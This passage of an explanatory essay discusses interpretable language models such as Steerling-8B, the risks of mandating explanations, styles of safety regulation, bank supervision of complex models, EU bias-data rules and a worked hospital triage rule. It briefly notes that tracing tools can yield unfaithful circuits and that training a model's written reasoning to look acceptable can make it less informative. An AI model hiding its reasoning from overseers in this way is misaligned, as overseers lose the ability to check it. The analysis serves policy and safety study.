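score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see which named concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that varied about a thousandfold. They found a small, fixed penalty that did not grow with scale. They also compared the finished model with others of similar size:

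| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B beats two of the models on average and trails the other four by 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of that gap arises because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. Comparing the model with and without its concept layer is therefore a better way to measure the effect of interpretability, and the result contradicts the view that an interpretable language model must be hundreds of times more expensive.

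However, Steerling-8B is readable in a much weaker sense than the sparse models. Each word can draw on up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. By the researchers' measure, the concept layer and its unnamed concepts account for about 88% of the score on average. When the researchers removed the remainder, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, the model lost enough ability that they restored it. The network that selects which concepts apply is still a black box, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

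Steerling-8B is also small. Training it took 7.6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The penalty may stay small at that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

Other designs fall between these two. Barez and colleagues describe a method that limits which earlier words each part of the network can consult, with little loss of performance. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace a central component of the usual design with one whose parts come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", and report that it scales well. But the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that language models built to be interpretable typically do worse on large, complex tasks. So far, the designs that lose little performance explain only part of the model, and the one that fully explains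 individual computations is too expensive to use at the frontier.

### What a mandate would do now

Since no current method explains a frontier model well enough to certify it, a regulator who required a full explanation would in effect ban new frontier models. That might still reduce the risk of disaster, but only by delaying the models, and a pause would do the same without anyone having to decide what counts as an explanation. The argument for a mandate rather than a pause is that companies could meet the mandate by making progress in interpretability, which would give them a strong reason to fund the research.

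A regulator who accepted less than a full explanation might get something that only looks like one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a leading tool for tracing a model's computations, using a toy model whose workings were already known. The tool could replace a multi-step computation with a simpler one that gave the same answers. A company that had to submit explanations would have an incentive to prefer the simpler version. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but training them to make that reasoning look acceptable can make it less informative.

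Barez and colleagues warn that the worst effect may be false confidence, if people believe a model is safe because researchers have examined some of its circuits while the danger lies in others. Later results would eventually expose such a mistake in a hospital score, but they might come too late to prevent a rare disaster. That risk of delay makes explanations most valuable for frontier models, and it also makes bad explanations most dangerous there.

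A mandate could also move development to less careful companies or countries, a larger version of the way safety work can shift between firms. Suppose careful developers do 80% of frontier work and careless ones 20%, and the careless ones' work is twice as risky. If the careful developers' risk is 1 for each unit of work, the total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Now suppose a mandate halves the careful developers' risk, but a share s of all the work moves to the careless ones. The total becomes

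0.5(0.8 − s) + 2(0.2 + s) = 0.8 + 1.5s,

which is more than 1.2 if s exceeds about 27%. A third of the careful developers' work would have to move before the rule backfired. That seems unlikely if the rule covers every model sold in a large market, wherever its developer is based. The 2023 blog post also suggests that if the United States became eager to enforce such a law, the same arguments would probably persuade China.

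But if explanations reduce the careful developers' risk by only 10%, the rule backfires once about 7% of all the work has moved. The smaller reduction is more plausible because current methods are poor.

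## Writing rules that allow for these effects

A regulator who wants safer AI has alternatives to both a strict explanation mandate that frontier models cannot meet and a lax one that proves little. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has spent more than 20 years comparing other ways to write safety rules, mostly for older industries.

### Three kinds of standard

An outcome standard sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open. A method standard prescribes how to build or operate a system. A management standard requires the company to look for dangers in its own work, plan how to control them and keep records. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that the best choice depends mainly on how cheaply the regulator can measure the harm, how similar the companies are and how stable their technology is.

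| | Outcome standard | Method standard | Management standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Software that reads scans must find 90% of tumours | Lenders must use a points score | Developers must list possible failures, test for them and record the results |
| What the regulator must be able to measure | The harm, or something closely tied to it | Whether companies use the method | Whether the plan is sound and staff follow it |
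| How it fails | Companies pass the test without making people safer | The method is unsuitable or out of date | Companies produce paperwork and change nothing |
| When it suits | The harm is cheap to measure | Companies are alike and technology is stable | Companies differ and the harm is hard to measure |

Outcome standards suit narrow AI tools. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, note that an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that regulators could require software that analyses medical scans to match human performance, and raise the minimum later. It also notes that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) makes a similar objection to outcome standards for AI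 in general. The objection is strong for general-purpose models, because tests can easily miss their rare failures, but weak for software that reads scans, because doctors can check its answers with a biopsy.

Companies can also cheat on a measurable outcome. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese describes how Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only then. Other outcome standards fail because regulators measure too little. American medicine bottles once had to resist children but did not have to be easy for adults to open, so some adults left them open. Early airbags had to pass a test with dummies the size of an average man, and they turned out to put children and smaller adults at extra risk. Regulators later corrected both standards.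 In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese urges regulators to consider how they would enforce each alternative, but does not reject outcome standards.

A rule that allows only interpretable models is a method standard. An inspector can easily check compliance, but companies lose the incentive to look for something better, and the rule may outlast the facts that justified it. Method standards work better for a small problem with a known remedy. Coglianese and Crum's example is a rule that a chatbot must give crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

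For most AI, Coglianese and Crum prefer management standards, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast for regulators to prescribe methods. Food companies have worked under such standards for decades. American meat inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, meat companies must examine every stage of production and find the points where they can control a hazard. They set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record what they do when they miss it. Inspectors can read the records and take samples. The EU AI Act's risk-management duties for high-risk systems follow a similar pattern.

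Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning rules, and lower toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it. However, AI inspectors often have no equivalent to testing a sausage for bacteria, which lets a meat inspector expose a bad plan. Companies may then write plans only to satisfy the rule. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans.

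Inspectors therefore need to decide what would prove that a plan works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check whether people can oversee an AI system. Inspectors can use a checklist to confirm that the overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button, or they can run an experiment to find out whether the oversight is effective. A company could pass the checklist even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

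### A ten-week experiment in drafting

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week experiment in which researchers ran into the same problem while trying to write an explanation mandate. A sociology undergraduate drafted the rule, and a computer science undergraduate tried to comply with it, sometimes as badly as the wording allowed. A doctoral student and a professor advised each of them.

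After a week of background reading, they spent seven weeks on a repeating cycle:

1. **Plan:** the sociology student read about regulation, and the computer science student read about explanation methods.
2. **Act:** the sociology student wrote a draft. The computer science student then produced explanations and evidence for models that predicted, for example, heart disease or loan defaults.
3. **Observe:** the team discussed whether the response met the wording of the draft and its purpose.
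4. **Reflect:** they decided what to change the following week.

In one deliberately bad response, the computer science student trained a biased model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the explanation, the model gave age great weight in patients over 50 and little in anyone younger. The sociology side sensed a problem, and their questions helped to reveal the bias. Throughout the experiment, both sides could recognise a bad explanation even when they disagreed about what a good one would be. But these bad explanations were evasive, rambling or strangely short. The two sides might have missed the problems in a fluent and plausible one, just as hospital clinicians failed to spot biased models from their heat maps.

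The wording changed a great deal:

| Requirement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| State the "confidence" of each output | Nobody had defined confidence |
| Disclose and justify the method of "confidence scoring" | It could mean the model's confidence, its accuracy or a score from the explanation software |
| Follow "industry best practices" | The industry had not agreed on any |
| Be "concise, precise, and non-technical" | The engineers could not tell what was too technical |
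| Use no more than three lines of 12-point type | Explanations became worse, and there was no room for charts |

Of these, the team kept only the call for non-technical language, which it made more precise. By the seventh week, the draft stated its purpose and audience. It required a guide in non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13), with examples of good use and dangerous misuse. People affected by a decision would learn that AI had played a part, which significant personal data it had used and how to report a mistake.

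The most important change came in week six, when an engineering adviser asked how developers would prevent users from misunderstanding the model's output. The team realised that a chart or a reading level could not show whether users understood, and that developers would need to study people using the explanations. A rule requiring such a study is close to an outcome standard. Developers should count the errors people catch rather than ask whether they feel informed, because in the FCA's credit experiment the group best at spotting faulty logic felt the least confident. The week-seven draft required neither a study nor an error count, although the team had come to see such studies as valuable evidence.

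Another episode shows why the advisers' approval is not enough. The sociology side liked a Shapley chart for heart disease because it included cholesterol, which patients can change, as well as age and sex, which they can't. But Shapley attribution does not show how the prediction would change if a patient's cholesterol fell, so the chart lacked some of the information the team had chosen it for.

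Nahar and colleagues concluded that close collaboration over several weeks can produce workable drafts. They present their observations as hypotheses, since one pair of students worked with public data and did not release a product. The researchers also judged their own success and had no second team using an ordinary drafting process for comparison. A company with millions at stake would look harder for loopholes than a student on a summer programme. The experiment tested whether people could understand and apply a rule, not whether the rule would reduce harm. It still supports the simple precaution of having someone try to comply badly with a rule before it becomes law.

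### Allowing banks to use less explainable models

Banking supervisors face a similar choice when a bank's most accurate model is also hard to explain. In a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose accepting some of these models, though this is their own view rather than the institution's policy.

A bank would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If it were clearly and significantly better, supervisors could let the bank use it even though it fell somewhat short of their explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as:

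- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results
- continuous monitoring and stronger human oversight
- a circuit breaker that stops the model automatically in extreme conditions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can lower its required capital below the amount set by a standard formula. Suppose the formula requires £100 million and the bank's model only £60 million. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, the floor is 72.5%, so in a simplified calculation the bank must hold £72.5 million. A floor of 85% would raise this to £85 million. If the bank really needed £80 million, the stricter floor would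 ensure it had enough capital even though nobody had found the model's error.

But if the model was right that £60 million was enough, the floor would make the bank hold £25 million more than it needed and give it less reason to build an accurate model.

CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, agrees in *Explainability of an AI system* that existing rules, strictly applied, would in effect prohibit the most advanced models, but it is cautious about accepting a limited shortfall in explainability. Supervisors have no agreed scale for explainability, so two of them could reach opposite decisions about the same model. They would also need staff who can judge the evidence, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues concede is not trivial.

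The performance test is also easy to weaken. If a bank compares its neural network with a crude formula, the network will usually do better, even if a good additive model would have matched it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canadian work that questions whether complex models are always more accurate. A model may also look clearly better in years when few borrowers default, then fail in a recession. Supervisors should therefore choose the simpler model for the comparison themselves and include a recession among the test scenarios.

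The safeguards have weaknesses too. People often fail to catch a model's errors, so human oversight may not make up for a missing explanation. A circuit breaker is useful only if the bank has another way to make decisions once the model stops. No safeguard gives a refused borrower the reasons that American law requires, so a waiver for internal risk management should not extend to the duty to give those reasons.

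Even so, the proposals are better than a ban because they make banks show what they would gain from complexity. They are most convincing for uses where supervisors can measure losses and limit the damage, as they can with bank capital.

### Using sensitive data to find discrimination

Sometimes a protective rule gets in the way of safety work, and lawmakers have to fix it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* that an employer cannot easily check whether its hiring software discriminates by ethnicity without knowing the applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR bans the use of such data, with some exceptions. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) notes that many organisations may therefore not hold it.

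Software can infer ethnicity from a postcode even without racial data. Coglianese and Crum warn that strict bans on racial data can backfire if they keep developers from finding the resulting bias.

The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 replaced that permission with a broader one, Article 4a, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and developers and deployers of other AI. These newly covered developers and deployers may use the data only to look for bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

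The use must be strictly necessary, a requirement that the law firm VdA says lawmakers reinstated in the final text. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies modern security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
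- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data.

Lawmakers postponed the duties in the part of the Act that contained the old permission. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that developers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for those duties. But the wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

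This is a sensible repair because it removes the obstacle and keeps most of the privacy protection, but two of the conditions may still cause trouble. In Amsterdam, bias reappeared in the opposite direction after the city had corrected it in testing. A company that deleted its data after the first correction would have to collect them again to notice such a reversal. The ban on access by other parties could also keep out independent auditors, who are often better placed than the company to report an embarrassing result. Regulators could reduce both problems by explaining when a correction counts as finished and how an auditor may work on the company's premises.

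### Redrafting a rule for hospital triage

Lawmakers can look for such problems before they pass a rule. Suppose a health ministry wants to regulate the models that help emergency departments decide whom to treat first. All the figures in this example are invented. Its first draft reads:

> Hospital triage models must be interpretable.

This draft names a method but no harm. Officials decide that the harm is a missed emergency, meaning a patient whom the hospital rates as non-urgent and who dies or enters intensive care within 24 hours. They count missed emergencies per 50,000 visits, not as a share of all emergencies. Prompt treatment keeps some patients out of intensive care, so a hospital that treated urgent patients well would record fewer emergencies in total, and its share of missed ones would look worse. The draft becomes:

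> To reduce missed emergencies, hospital triage models must be interpretable.

Next, officials establish the baseline. The country has 100 hospitals with 50,000 emergency visits each a year:

| Present method | Hospitals | Missed emergencies per hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Points score | 20 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Nurses without a model | 40 | 160 | 6,400 |
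| All | 100 | | 13,200 |

More than two-thirds of missed emergencies happen in hospitals that the draft would not affect, because they use a points score or no model. Officials widen it:

> Every hospital must reduce missed emergencies. Triage models must be interpretable.

They then ask hospitals and suppliers how they would respond. Of the 40 hospitals with a black-box model, ten expect to buy a good additive model, which would miss 105 emergencies a year at each hospital. Twenty would choose a cheap points score, and ten would go back to nurses alone. Missed emergencies across the 40 hospitals would rise from 4,000 to 5,450 a year. Officials estimate that staff who can read a model would find faults in it, preventing 15 misses a year at each of the 30 hospitals that still used one. That would reduce the total to 5,000, still 1,000 more than without the rule.

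If all 40 hospitals chose the additive model, the total would instead fall to 3,600. The rule therefore has to steer hospitals towards a good replacement. Suppliers also say they might attach a post-hoc explanation to a black-box model and call it interpretable, so officials define the term. They set the permitted loss of accuracy at ten misses, below the 15 that they expect inspection to prevent, which is the same break-even reasoning as in the earlier hospital example:

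> Every hospital must reduce missed emergencies. A hospital must replace a black-box model if a model that staff can follow from input to output would miss at most ten more emergencies a year when tested on the hospital's own records.

Officials now compare this with the alternatives. They assume that 30 of the 40 hospitals would find a suitable replacement. For a management standard, they assume that half of the 60 hospitals with models would search for faults seriously and prevent eight misses each. For an outcome standard, they assume that every hospital would meet a limit of 130:

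| Rule | Missed emergencies a year |
|---|---|
| Original draft | 14,200 |
| No rule | 13,200 |
| Management standard: search for faults and keep records | 12,960 |
| Replacement only if the new model passes the test | 12,900 |
| Outcome standard: limit of 130 per hospital | 11,800 |
| Limit of 130 and tested replacement | 11,500 |

The limit does most of the good because it reaches the hospitals with the worst results. But a hospital could meet it by rating nearly everyone urgent, and the sickest patients would then wait longer. Officials therefore add a second limit. They also average the results over three years, because a hospital with a true average of 130 would exceed 141 by chance about one year in six:

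> Every hospital must keep missed emergencies to 130 or fewer per 50,000 visits, averaged over three years, without rating a larger share of patients urgent than it does now.

The duty to replace black-box models stays in the draft, but it rests on a guess that reading a model prevents 15 misses a year. Officials test this in 20 of the hospitals with black-box models. They choose ten at random to switch for a year while the other ten keep their models. If the guess is right, the hospitals that switch will miss about 900 emergencies and the others about 1,000.

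The pilot also needs a stopping condition, which officials set before it begins so that nobody can explain away a bad result. They will stop if the hospitals that switched have missed at least 65 more emergencies than the others after six months. If the two kinds of model were equally safe, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 50 pilots. If switching increased misses by 20%, the check would detect it about six times in seven. Real hospitals differ in more ways than chance, so officials would also compare each one with its own previous results. The old models stay installed so that hospitals can return to them the same day. The draft gains another clause:

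> The duty to replace black-box models applies first to ten hospitals for one year. It ends if, after six months, they have missed at least 65 more emergencies than ten hospitals that kept their models.

Finally, officials set a review date. A new black-box model may widen the gap in accuracy, or a better additive model may close it. Suppliers could make smaller improvements in the meantime under a change plan approved in advance, like those for medical devices. At the review, officials will count missed emergencies again and find out what hospitals now use. The replacement duty will lapse unless the evidence still supports it, but the limit on missed emergencies will stay, because it does not depend on any particular technology. If the pilot succeeds, the rule for all hospitals will read:

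> 1. Every hospital must keep missed emergencies to 130 per 50,000 visits, averaged over three years, without rating a larger share of patients urgent than it does now.
> 2. A hospital must replace a black-box model if a model that staff can follow from input to output would miss no more than ten extra emergencies a year on the hospital's own records.
> 3. Clause 2 lapses after three years unless the regulator publishes new evidence that it reduces missed emergencies.
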